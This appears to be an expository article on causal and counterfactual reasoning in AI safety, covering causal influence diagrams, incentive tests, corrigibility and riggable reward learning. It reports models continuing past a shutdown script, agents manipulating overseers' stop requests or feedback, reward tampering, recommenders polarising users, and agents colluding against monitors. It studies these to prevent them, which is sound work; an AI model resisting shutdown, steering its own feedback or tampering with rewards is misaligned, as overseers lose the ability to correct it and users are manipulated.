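# Causal and counterfactual reasoning in value learning and controllability of AI systems

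## What it means to ask what would have happened

Researchers in AI safety use causal models, which are mathematical descriptions of what influences what, to study whether an AI system can steer either what it learns about people's wishes or whether people stop it. A music service that infers a listener's taste from what she plays also chooses much of what she hears, so it can shape the taste it measures. A software agent with access to the computer it runs on may be able to delete the script that would shut it down. Whether a system scores better by doing such things depends on what would happen if it did them and what would happen if it did something else. Different ways of making that comparison can give opposite answers.

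### Value learning, corrigibility and controllability

Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, answers or feedback, and acting on the result. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the difficulty as learning from people who are inconsistent and may be less intelligent than the system studying them. Another difficulty, which has little to do with intelligence, is that the system's own behaviour affects the clicks, ratings and typed corrections it learns from.

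Corrigibility is an agent's acceptance of correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who give it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four minimum criteria. A corrigible agent

1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least notifies the programmers;
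4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

Soares and colleagues expect almost all agents to fail these criteria by default. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function U (a numerical score for outcomes), and its programmers want to replace U with another function, U*. The replacement usually leads to a low score under U, because the agent will no longer be maximising U. So the agent has a reason to prevent it, even if it knows that its programmers meant to install U* all along.

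In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that an argument for catastrophic risk needs more premises than this. An agent may have many goals, and one of them, such as respect for people's preferences, could outweigh its reasons to keep running. Thorstad also doubts that the experiments so far provide strong evidence. In the most comprehensive one, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) still managed to answer later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown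 was happening.

This result comes from one task, with models from 2025. It shows that a system can sometimes keep running past a shutdown, but not why. The model may have been avoiding shutdown itself, or it may just have been continuing with the maths. To tell these apart, we have to ask what the model would have done if the shutdown had not interrupted its task.

Controllability is the degree to which people can stop or redirect a system, whatever its goals. It depends on the machine, the people and the switches together. A chess program is easy to control even though it has no mechanism for accepting correction. An agent that would obey every order is still poorly controlled if nobody is watching it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) therefore places formal conditions on the human as well as the agent. It also reports that no algorithm developed by then satisfied all four of the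 criteria above.

A system designed to learn people's values can still need an off switch. Soares and colleagues give a deliberately crude example. Programmers build an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it uncertain about what produces satisfaction, expecting that they can always voice their displeasure. The agent studies whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists being turned off while it drugs people. It was uncertain about the facts, but the mistake was in the formula, which gave the programmers no way to correct it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper on machines that learn a person's goals by cooperating with that person, concludes that a shutdown button should still work when the designers have misspecified the goals. Nayebi (2026) similarly distinguishes specifying all of human value from the more neutral target of keeping a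 system open to correction. A designer therefore has to address both value learning and correction, though the same mathematics serves for each.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) defines causal influence in terms of intervention. A causes B if an externally generated change to A would also change B, which is different from A and B being correlated. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing is asking what you can infer about one thing from observing another. Doing is asking what will happen if you act ("if I brake hard, will I avoid the accident?"). Imagining is asking, after the fact, what would have happened otherwise ("was it the braking that prevented the accident?").

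Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the gap between seeing and doing with a clinic that offers two treatments, A and B. Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, and the physicians give A to everyone at 0.8 or above and B to everyone else. A patient recovers on A if her age is below 0.4, and on B if it is below 0.3. (The paper leaves the difference between the two recovery thresholds as a free parameter, set here to 0.1.) In the clinic's records, nobody recovers on A, because only the oldest patients get it, while 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% recover on B. But if the physicians assigned treatments without regard to age, 40% would recover on A and 30% on B. An analyst who relied on the records would wrongly conclude that B is the better treatment, and a system that learns from logs of other people's decisions can make the same error.

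The clinic example is a structural causal model, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's formalism for this kind of reasoning. Such a model has random background factors (here, age), a probability distribution over them, and one equation for each remaining variable (here, treatment and recovery). Each equation determines its variable's value from other variables and background factors, and no variable depends on itself, even indirectly. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which every variable has its own background factor and these factors are independent of one another.

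An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside the model. It replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the clinic, do(treatment = A) replaces the physicians' rule for choosing treatment, so age no longer distorts the comparison. The value that another variable Y takes in the altered model is its potential response, written Y_x.

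A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if some variable had been different, so answering it requires using what we know about that case. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this in *Causality: A Brief Introduction* with a garden. It rains with probability 30%, the sprinkler runs whenever it is not raining, and the grass turns green only if it gets water from the rain or the sprinkler. Today the grass is green and the sprinkler is running. The counterfactual question is whether the grass would still be green if someone had kept the sprinkler off this morning.

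1. Update the background factors on what happened. The sprinkler is on, so it is not raining, and the probability of rain drops from 30% to zero.
2. Intervene, by setting the sprinkler to off.
3. Run the equations again. With no rain and no sprinkler, the grass is not green.

If someone had switched off the sprinkler on an arbitrary day, without looking at the weather, the grass would have been green with probability 30%. The counterfactual probability for today is zero, because what we know about today's weather rules out green grass without the sprinkler.

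### A recommender that changes its user

Recommender systems can raise their scores by making users more predictable instead of serving the tastes users already have. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses this concern as its main example. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists preventing a recommender from polarising its users among the uses of causal models in AI safety. In the small model of Everitt and colleagues, a recommender shows a political or an apolitical post (D), the post affects the user's opinion (O), and the post and opinion together affect clicks (U). The numbers below are made up for illustration.

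| Post shown | Chance that the user becomes polarised | Click rate if mild | Click rate if polarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Apolitical | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

To find the expected clicks under each intervention, weight the click rates by the chance of each opinion:

- do(D = political): 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.60
- do(D = apolitical): 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47

A recommender that maximises clicks therefore shows the political post. But is it doing so because users like political posts, or because political posts produce users who click on them? Neither total can answer that. What answers it is a nested counterfactual, in which one potential response goes inside another. Show the political post, but give the user the opinion that she would have had after the apolitical one:

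- political post, opinion as after the apolitical post: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35

No user ever sees the political post while holding the opinions the apolitical post would have left them with, but the model still defines a value for this combination, 0.35 clicks. That is 0.12 less than the 0.47 for the apolitical post. Letting the political post change opinions as well adds 0.25, which brings the total to 0.60. Changing the user's opinions therefore accounts for more than the whole 0.13-click advantage of the political post.

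The same calculation works for both of the opening questions. If we replace opinion with the feedback that the system learns from, the nested counterfactual gives the score of an action when the action cannot alter that feedback. If we instead replace opinion with whether the overseer presses the button, it gives the score of flattering the overseer when flattery cannot change that decision. If we mark the post as a decision and clicks as the utility to maximise, the model becomes a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with special nodes for decisions and utilities, as in *Math for AI safety* (2026).

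An experiment that shows posts at random and counts clicks is enough to estimate the figures of 0.60 and 0.47. The figure of 0.35 also requires the assumption that the background factors behind opinion are independent of those behind clicking. If some users have a temperament that makes them both easy to polarise and quick to click, the simple weighting no longer holds.

Answering questions about a particular user takes still more information. Suppose a user saw the political post and became polarised, and we want the probability that the apolitical post would have polarised her too. If each user has a single level of susceptibility, so that the apolitical post polarises the most susceptible 10% and the political post the most susceptible 60%, the probability is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. If separate, unrelated factors determine her reaction to each kind of post, it is 10%. Both models fit the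 table exactly, and no experiment that shows each user only one post can distinguish them. Claims about what a given person would have wanted therefore depend on the model's equations, which the data may not determine.

### When the agent is part of the model

All of these calculations assume that an intervention replaces only the equations it targets. Bareinboim and colleagues state this as a rule that "all other equations remain the same". The assumption is clearly reasonable for the sprinkler, but Hammond and colleagues still add a condition to their example. They write that making the grass green tomorrow has no effect on the sprinkler today, assuming that no one predicts the intervention.

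Other parties can often predict what an AI system will do, because they can copy its code or weights, inspect them, and run the copy, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out. When an action can be predicted, intervening on it and conditioning on it can favor different choices, as in Newcomb's problem. A predictor with a 99% record has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take the open box, which holds a thousand. Intervening on your action doesn't change the contents, so taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more whatever the closed box holds. Conditioning on your action favors taking one box, with an expected payoff of about $990,000 against $11,000 for taking both. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky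 and Soares, 2017) intervenes on the output of the decision procedure instead, and since the predictor's forecast depends on that procedure, it also recommends taking one box.

In a version closer to shutdown, developers test a copy of an agent in a simulation and will deploy the original only if the copy leaves its off switch alone. An agent that evaluates its physical act treats the developers' verdict as already settled, so the verdict gives it no reason to leave the switch alone. An agent that evaluates its decision rule does have a reason, because it treats the copy's behaviour and the verdict as depending on its own choice. However, some safety proposals use several AI agents to police one another, and MacDermott and colleagues note that agents that reason about shared decision rules may find it easier to collude against their overseers.

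The problem can arise without a predictor. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code and can take either five dollars or ten. If it is certain that it will take the ten, then taking the five has probability zero, and the expected value conditional on taking the five is zero divided by zero. Adding a little randomness removes the division by zero, but Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that it does not fully repair the reasoning, because conditioning on an out-of-character act also means conditioning on whatever odd circumstance would have caused it.

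An agent that reasons by proof can take five dollars when it could have taken ten. Suppose the agent searches for proofs about the payoffs and takes the five if it proves the sentence "if I take five I get five, and if I take ten I get zero". If that sentence were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. This argument proves that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove this about a sentence, one can also prove the sentence itself. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

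A do-intervention avoids both the zero and the circular proof, but only if the model contains a separate part, "my decision", that can be overwritten while the rest is left unchanged. An agent that models itself as part of the world has no obvious part to overwrite. Current AI systems may not intervene in this way either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of agents that predict themselves along with their surroundings, uses conditioning partly because foundation models (large models trained on broad data) estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow causal intervention. A system that plans by using such a model to predict what usually follows an action could repeat the clinic's mistake with its own behaviour.

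MacDermott and colleagues propose drawing the agent's decision rule as a separate variable from the decision. A modeller can then intervene on the decision, as when an engineer unexpectedly overrides a single output, or on the rule, as when a company ships a new policy and everyone adapts. The two interventions will often have much the same effect for a recommender whose users never think about its code. Their effects differ once users, overseers or other machines respond to what they expect the system to do. The modeller then has to decide which intervention matches the real choice, because the equations do not determine this.

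## Drawing the system as a causal diagram and reading off its incentives

The recommender calculation needed click rates and polarisation rates that a designer rarely has, especially before the system exists. But she usually knows which things can affect which, because she chose the system's inputs and objective. A causal influence diagram records only these relationships, as arrows. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proved that a set of tests can rule out an incentive from the arrows alone, whatever the numbers are.

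### Drawing the diagram

A causal influence diagram has decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it maximises, and ordinary nodes for everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an information link, meaning the agent can see that variable when it decides. All other arrows stand for causal influence.

If we also write down the equations and the background factors, we get a structural causal influence model. Only the decision lacks an equation. The agent supplies one by adopting a policy, a rule for turning what it sees into a choice. The result is an ordinary structural causal model like the one for the sprinkler. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total utility.

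Everitt and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts its applicants' grades. In their hypothetical cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. The predictor takes each applicant's gender and high school as inputs.

1. List the variables: race, gender, high school, education, grade, predicted grade and accuracy.
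2. Mark the decision (predicted grade) and the utility (accuracy).
3. Draw the causal arrows: race → high school → education → grade → accuracy, and predicted grade → accuracy.
4. Draw the information links, from gender and high school to predicted grade.
5. Remove the links from observations that cannot help the agent.
6. Apply the tests in the next part to whichever variables you are worried about.

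For step 3, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the rule that a directed path should run from X to Y if and only if changing X from outside could affect Y. The modeller still has to choose how finely to divide the world into variables.

She also has to decide which variables matter to the utility. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) proposes a principle for this. Once we hold fixed everything that a variable directly affects, the value of that variable should depend on nothing else except, possibly, its own causes. For example, if we already know whether an antibiotic will clear a patient's symptoms and whether the patient will react badly to it, a risk factor for the bad reaction should make no further difference to the value of giving the antibiotic.

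Step 5 uses d-separation, a standard test of whether one variable in the diagram can carry information about another. The test considers every route between the two variables, regardless of which way the arrows point. In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), knowing B closes the route, because A then adds nothing about C. If both arrows point to B (A → B ← C), the route starts closed, and knowing B, or something B affects, opens it. An observation cannot improve the decision if every route from that observation to the utilities the decision affects is closed, given the decision and the other observations.

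Gender affects accuracy only through the predicted grade, which is known once the agent has decided, so the link from gender to the predicted grade is removed. The link from high school stays because high school also affects accuracy through education and the actual grade, which the predictor can't observe.

The head-to-head case is less intuitive. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends how many calories to eat, using a fitness tracker's step count as a proxy for physical activity. An estimate of walking distance computed from the step count adds no information beyond the step count itself. The tracker's firmware is unrelated to how active the user is, but knowing about it still helps the system, because 10,000 recorded steps mean less exercise if the firmware overcounts.

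### Four tests

Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper covers four concepts. "Pruned diagram" in the table means the diagram after step 5.

| Concept | What it means for a variable X | What the diagram must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could reach a higher expected utility if it saw X before deciding | X is not downstream of the decision, and a link from X to the decision would survive step 5 |
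| Response incentive | Every optimal policy changes its decision under some intervention on X | A directed path from X to the decision in the pruned diagram |
| Value of control | The agent could reach a higher expected utility if it also chose the equation for X | A directed path from X to a utility in the pruned diagram |
| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, giving X the value it would have had after some other decision changes the expected utility | A directed path from the decision through X to a utility |

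All four tests are sound, meaning that if a diagram lacks the required feature, no choice of equations can produce the incentive. They are also complete, meaning that if the diagram has the feature, at least one choice of equations produces the incentive, so no test based only on the arrows could rule out more incentives.

Value of information and value of control, two older concepts from decision analysis, are too broad as predictions of behaviour. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it has no way to do so, and that a pilot would gain from knowing the plane's altitude even if the sensors are broken beyond repair. The two newer concepts add a feasibility requirement. A response incentive exists only if the variable can affect the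 decision, and an instrumental control incentive exists only if the decision can affect the variable.

The formal condition for an instrumental control incentive uses the nested counterfactual from the recommender example. U_{X_d} is the utility when X takes the value it would have under decision d, written X_d, but everything else follows from the agent's actual decision. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, U_{X_d} and U have different expected values given what the agent observes.

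The corresponding test has a short proof. If no directed path runs from the decision D through X to a utility U, then either D cannot affect X or X cannot affect U. If D cannot affect X, then X_d is the value X had anyway, so substituting it changes nothing. If X cannot affect U, then changing X does not change U. In both cases the two expected values are equal, so there is no incentive.

Now suppose that such a path does exist. We only need to find one model with an incentive. Let D be 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. Then U equals D, so the only optimal choice is D = 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under D = 0, the rest of the path copies that 0 and the utility drops to 0.

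### Grades and clicks

In the pruned grade diagram, a directed path runs from race through high school to the predicted grade. The diagram therefore allows a response incentive on race but not on gender, because step 5 removed gender's only link. A poorly designed predictor might still use gender, but at least one optimal predictor does not.

A decision is counterfactually unfair if it would have been different had the person's race or gender been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is unfair in this sense exactly when the sensitive attribute has a response incentive. In that case, more training will not remove the unfairness, since even a perfectly trained predictor would have it.

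Their remedy is to hide the high school from the predictor. This removes the response incentive on race, but in this small diagram it also leaves the predictor with no useful input. It also gives race value of information, which race lacked when the high school was an input because it added nothing to what the school already revealed about grades. If some other input turns out to correlate with race, the predictor will have an incentive to use that input.

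In the recommender's diagram, a path runs from post through opinion to clicks, so there can be an instrumental control incentive on opinion. Clicks drop from 0.60 to 0.35 when the political post cannot change opinions, which shows that the incentive exists. A fuller version of the diagram includes the opinions the user held beforehand. These have value of control, because the recommender could get more clicks if they were different, but no instrumental control incentive, because its choice of post cannot affect them.

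The same arrows are also compatible with no incentive. Suppose everyone clicks on political posts at a rate of 0.6, whatever their opinions. The political post still wins by 0.60 to 0.47, and it still polarises 60% of users. But changing their opinions no longer affects the clicks it gets, so polarisation is only a side effect. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines an impact incentive to cover such cases. It exists if every optimal policy moves a variable away from where a chosen baseline policy would have left it, for whatever reason. The diagram allows one whenever the decision leads to the variable and to a utility, even along separate paths.

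We also can't tell from an instrumental control incentive which way the agent will push the variable. If polarised users in the original table clicked on political posts at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the political post would earn 0.42 and the apolitical post would win with 0.47. Substituting the opinions that the political post would have produced lowers the 0.47 to 0.32, so the recommender now has an incentive to keep its users mild.

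### Stop signals and repeated decisions

Ideally, an agent has a response incentive for a stop signal (a reason to act on the signal) but no instrumental control incentive (a reason to influence whether people send it).

An agent that cares only about its task fails to respond to a request to stop. Suppose it earns a point for each maths problem it solves, and it can obey or ignore the request. If the request affects only what the agent sees, it can affect the score only through the agent's decision. The request is in the same position as gender in the grade diagram, and step 5 removes its link. The agent has a response incentive only if the request is connected to the utility in some other way. For example, people might ask for a stop when continuing would do harm that the utility counts, or the objective might depend on the request.

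Avoiding the control incentive is harder, because the agent usually acts before the request as well as after it. The theorems from 2021 cover a single decision, which is enough for a classifier or for an agent whose whole policy we treat as one choice. With several decisions, an incentive at one can depend on what the agent does at another. Carey illustrates this with a two-digit combination lock whose code is 99. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if it enters 9 first, but not if it enters 8 first, because the second digit then no longer matters.

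Carey shows that the tests can still rule out incentives in such cases. An analyst treats every decision except one as an ordinary variable and applies the single-decision test for a given incentive. If the diagram fails the test, the agent does not have that incentive at the remaining decision, whatever policy it follows at the others.

This applies to an agent that first acts in front of its overseer, then sees whether she asks it to stop, and then stops or carries on. If its early behaviour can influence her request, and stopping affects its utility, then a directed path runs from that behaviour through the request and the later decision to the utility. The link from the request to the decision is the response we wanted. So exactly when the agent has good reason to heed the request, the diagram cannot rule out an incentive to manipulate it. A designer can try to cut the path at a different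 link, or keep the path and set the payoffs so that its effect is exactly zero. Later sections examine both approaches.

Other extensions are less complete. Carey reports a sound and complete test for value of information with several decisions, provided the agent forgets nothing relevant to its later choices. For agents that forget more, he proves only part of what a complete test would need. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* extends the models to recurring decisions, constrained choices, and memory that is part of the model, but it still covers only one agent.

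Lewis Hammond and colleagues have built a version with several agents, but Carey leaves the full analysis of incentives in that setting to future work. Assuming that a rival always plays its best response may rule out some incentives that the single-agent tests allow. But a rival that can observe the agent's policy and respond to it may create a path of influence that the diagram doesn't contain.

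### How a diagram can mislead

Two diagrams can fit exactly the same data and imply different incentives. In an example from the appendix to Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper, a decision D is 0 or 1 and a variable W always equals D. The utility is W + D in one version and 2D in the other, so the two produce identical data under any policy. But suppose the agent chooses D = 1 and we set W to what it would have been under D = 0. The utility falls from 2 to 1 in the W + D version, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on W, but it stays at 2 in the 2D version, where the agent has no such incentive. Similarly, if a recommender's users always adopt the opinion in the post they see, we can't tell from a log of posts, opinions and clicks whether the opinions affect the clicks. To find out, we would have to change opinions without changing the posts.

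A missing arrow or variable can hide an incentive. In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward, actions affect the state of the world and a fixed function turns each state into a reward. Actions can't change that function, so the diagram contains no incentive to tamper with it. But on a real machine, some physical component computes the reward. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues redraw the diagram with the reward function as a variable that actions can change, which adds a path from action through reward function to reward.

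A diagram can leave out ways that an agent could influence the real system. For example, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues cite a demonstration that the right sequence of moves can make the game Super Mario World run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its own score. Value of control is a poor predictor of behaviour, but it helps here because it identifies the variables an agent would gain from controlling if it could, which is where a forgotten arrow would do the most damage.

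The result can also depend on which part of a system the modeller treats as the agent. Carey describes a reinforcement learner that estimates the future reward from each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. If we model the whole learner as an agent maximising reward, the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on the future state of the world. If we model only the part that picks the highest estimate, the future state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears, even though the machine and any harm it does are the same. Tests for whether a system is an agent may help with this choice, but Carey notes that they too depend on how the modeller classifies the variables.

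Even when a diagram correctly shows that an agent has no incentive to control one variable, the agent may have an incentive to control a close substitute. Carey, Langlois and colleagues warn that controlling the substitute can lead to the same decisions.

When the tests allow an incentive, they don't show how likely or how strong it is. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues suggest, by analogy with a known theorem about d-separation, that almost any choice of probabilities would produce an incentive that the arrows permit. Carey still listed this as unproven in 2024. Measuring an incentive's strength is even harder because it depends on nested counterfactuals, such as the recommender's 0.35, which no experiment can estimate without further assumptions.

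The theorems also assume that the agent behaves optimally, which real systems do not. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that systems tend towards optimal behaviour as they become more capable. They add that incentives often depend as much on what the agent believes as on how the world is. An agent that doesn't know its posts change opinions has no reason to exploit that effect, although trial and error could still lead it to the same behaviour.

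Carey judges that the concepts have succeeded in organising problems that researchers used to treat separately, such as manipulating users and interfering with training data, but he calls their use in designing real systems a partial success, with only a handful of experiments. One reason is that applying them requires causal knowledge that can be hard to get. To stop a recommender from exploiting its influence on users, a designer needs either the system's own causal model of that influence or good data on how tastes develop without it. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implies that any agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Carey replies that current systems aren't that general, and that whatever they have learned is spread across thousands or millions of parameters. He recommends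 starting from a safety problem and using diagrams where they help, instead of starting from the diagrams and looking for uses.

### Comparing whole proposals

A causal diagram needs less data when it describes a proposed design, because the proposal specifies most of the arrows. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues drew the leading designs for safe advanced AI in this notation. In ordinary supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, the labels do not depend on the system's answers, so it has no incentive to influence them. In debate, two systems argue in front of a person, who picks a winner. A path runs from each system's statements through the person's judgement to its reward, so each system has an incentive to control that judgement. The safety of debate then depends on whether the opposing system can expose a misleading argument. The notation fits some proposals badly,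 such as a large collection of narrow AI services, which may be highly capable as a whole without behaving like a single agent.

The most useful comparison is between reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, two ways for an agent to learn what a person wants. In reward modelling, the person gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, a model trained on that feedback computes the reward, and the agent maximises that reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the agent act in the same environment and share a goal that only the person knows, so the agent has to infer it from what she does.

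Both methods learn from human behaviour, but their causal diagrams differ. In reward modelling, the human's preferences affect the reward only through her feedback, which depends on what the agent has done. A directed path therefore runs from the agent's actions through the feedback to its later rewards, so the agent may have an incentive to steer the feedback. In the cooperative version, her preferences determine the reward directly. The agent may still gain reward by misleading her, because her actions also change the world, but misleading her cannot change what counts as success.

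Both diagrams treat her preferences as fixed, with no arrows leading into them. A diagram of a recommender that can change its users' tastes needs at least one arrow into their preferences.

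## Learning a reward function that the agent cannot steer

An agent that learns its reward function while acting may be able to choose its own goal, because its actions can affect the feedback it learns from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) identifies which learning processes allow this.

Suppose an office program has to find out whether to write the newsletter or audit the accounts. It can ask Ann or Bob, and the first answer settles the task. The newsletter earns 10 points if that is the task, and the audit, which is harder, earns 4. The program already knows that Ann will say "newsletter" and Bob will say "audit". To maximise its points, it asks Ann. Her answer tells it nothing new, and by choosing whom to ask, the program has chosen its task. (This is a variant of an example in which a child picks a career by picking which parent to ask.)

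### What makes a learning process riggable

A history h is the record of everything the agent does and observes. An environment μ gives the probability of each observation after each action. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible. A reward function R assigns a score to every complete history. A reward-learning process maps each complete history to a probability distribution over reward functions, written P(R | h). In the example, the process assigns probability 1 to the newsletter function given the history "asked Ann, heard newsletter".

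The process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to learning about a fact that the agent cannot change. Formally, there must be a rule P(R | μ), which assigns reward functions to environments without reference to the agent's actions, such that for every complete history

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) R be the average reward function after history h. The learning process is unriggable if, from any point in the interaction, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. Otherwise it is riggable.

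Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In outline:

1. Take any partial history g and any policy π. The expected probability of R is Σ_h P(h | g, π) P(R | h).
2. Substitute the definition of uninfluenceable and rearrange, to get Σ_μ P(R | μ) × [Σ_h P(h | g, π) P(μ | h)].
3. The bracket is the agent's average future belief in μ. It equals the present belief, P(μ | g), because no way of gathering evidence can shift a belief in a direction that the agent could predict.
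4. What remains is Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | g), which does not contain π.

Whether Ann and Bob's process meets these conditions depends on what the agent believes about them.

| The agent's prior | The process is |
|---|---|
| Ann and Bob agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Ann will say newsletter and Bob will say audit | Riggable |

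With independent answers, the agent has a 50% chance of each task whoever it asks, so it cannot rig the outcome. It still has influence, because no rule P(R | μ) is consistent with what it would learn in the environment where Ann would say newsletter and Bob would say audit. If the agent asks Ann and she says newsletter, it becomes certain of the newsletter while this environment is still possible, so the rule must assign the newsletter to this environment. If it asks Bob and he says audit, the same reasoning requires the rule to assign the audit instead.

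A designer can easily misjudge which row applies. If she treats the two answers as coin tosses but the agent can read Ann's email first, the agent can rig a process that she believes is unriggable.

### Unriggable is not enough

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show how an agent can influence a learning process without rigging it. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward so that it gets the point if the other side wins. With or without the swap, the learned reward function is "white wins" half the time and "black wins" half the time, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap and loses on purpose, because that is much easier than winning.

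The proof above has a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same average reward function after every history, provided the set of environments is large enough, as the set of all deterministic environments always is. However, the construction may need strange reward functions. When Ann's and Bob's answers are independent, it assigns 3/2 newsletter minus 1/2 audit to the environment where both would say newsletter, and an equal mixture of newsletter and audit to the environments where they disagree. If Ann says newsletter, the average over the two remaining environments is the newsletter function.

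Optimal behaviour depends only on these averages, so the substitute process leads to the same actions as the original, and the chess player would still throw the game. An uninfluenceable process offers protection only if the rule P(R | μ) also picks out something worth learning, such as what Ann wants.

Riggable processes have a worse problem. Suppose that asking Ann costs a point, whatever the task turns out to be.

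| | Score if the task is the newsletter | Score if the task is the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Ann | 9 | 3 |
| Ask Bob | 10 | 4 |

Asking Bob scores higher than asking Ann in both columns. But if the agent asks Ann, its task becomes the newsletter and it gets 9 points, while if it asks Bob, its task becomes the audit and it gets only 4. So the agent asks Ann, even though asking her is worse according to every reward function it might learn.

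Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent optimising an unriggable process never makes such a choice. They also prove that for every riggable process, the optimal agent would make such a choice under some relabelling of the reward functions that preserves weighted averages. A designer who tests a riggable process with one set of rewards and doesn't see this behaviour could still see it with another.

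### Learning from what people would have said

If we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward function itself. If we instead tell it to maximise what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it can still put a note in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so, because the note is not evidence of what that person would have written.

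Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a general repair. Choose a default policy π₀ and define

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h).

This is the distribution over reward functions that the original process would have produced in environment μ if the agent had followed the default. It does not depend on what the agent actually does, so the repaired process is uninfluenceable even if the original was not.

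They tested the repair in a small grid where an agent could walk to a pile of money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). The agent could first ask its mother or father which career to follow. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The default was to ask the mother, so her answer defined the correct career. If the ordinary learner asked nobody, it gave each career a weight of one half.

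| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the repaired learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, with even odds | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner wastes steps on a question whose answer it can already predict. In the second, it avoids a question because it can predict the answer, and it earns 4.9 by its own measure. These pathologies occurred in trained agents, so they are more than a mathematical possibility. But the experiment doesn't test whether the mother's answer was the right standard, because the researchers stipulated that it was.

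### Choosing the default and estimating the answer

The office program's task is the audit if its default is to ask Bob, and the newsletter if its default is to ask Ann. The repair stops the agent from choosing the task, but the designer now chooses it by setting the default.

The default can be a policy that would perform badly if the agent followed it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that is meant to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns reward for serving drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everyone a wristband. The paper's fix is to reward the robot for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had checked everybody's ID. Checking everybody would be a bad policy, with an expected score of −1, but it reveals who is an adult. With the new reward, the robot gives wristbands and drinks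 only to people it believes are old enough.

A default can influence people too. In a health experiment in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), participants who talked to an AI model that nobody had explicitly steered were less likely to strengthen their beliefs than participants who used flip cards. The experiment compared two influences, so it doesn't show what participants would have believed with neither.

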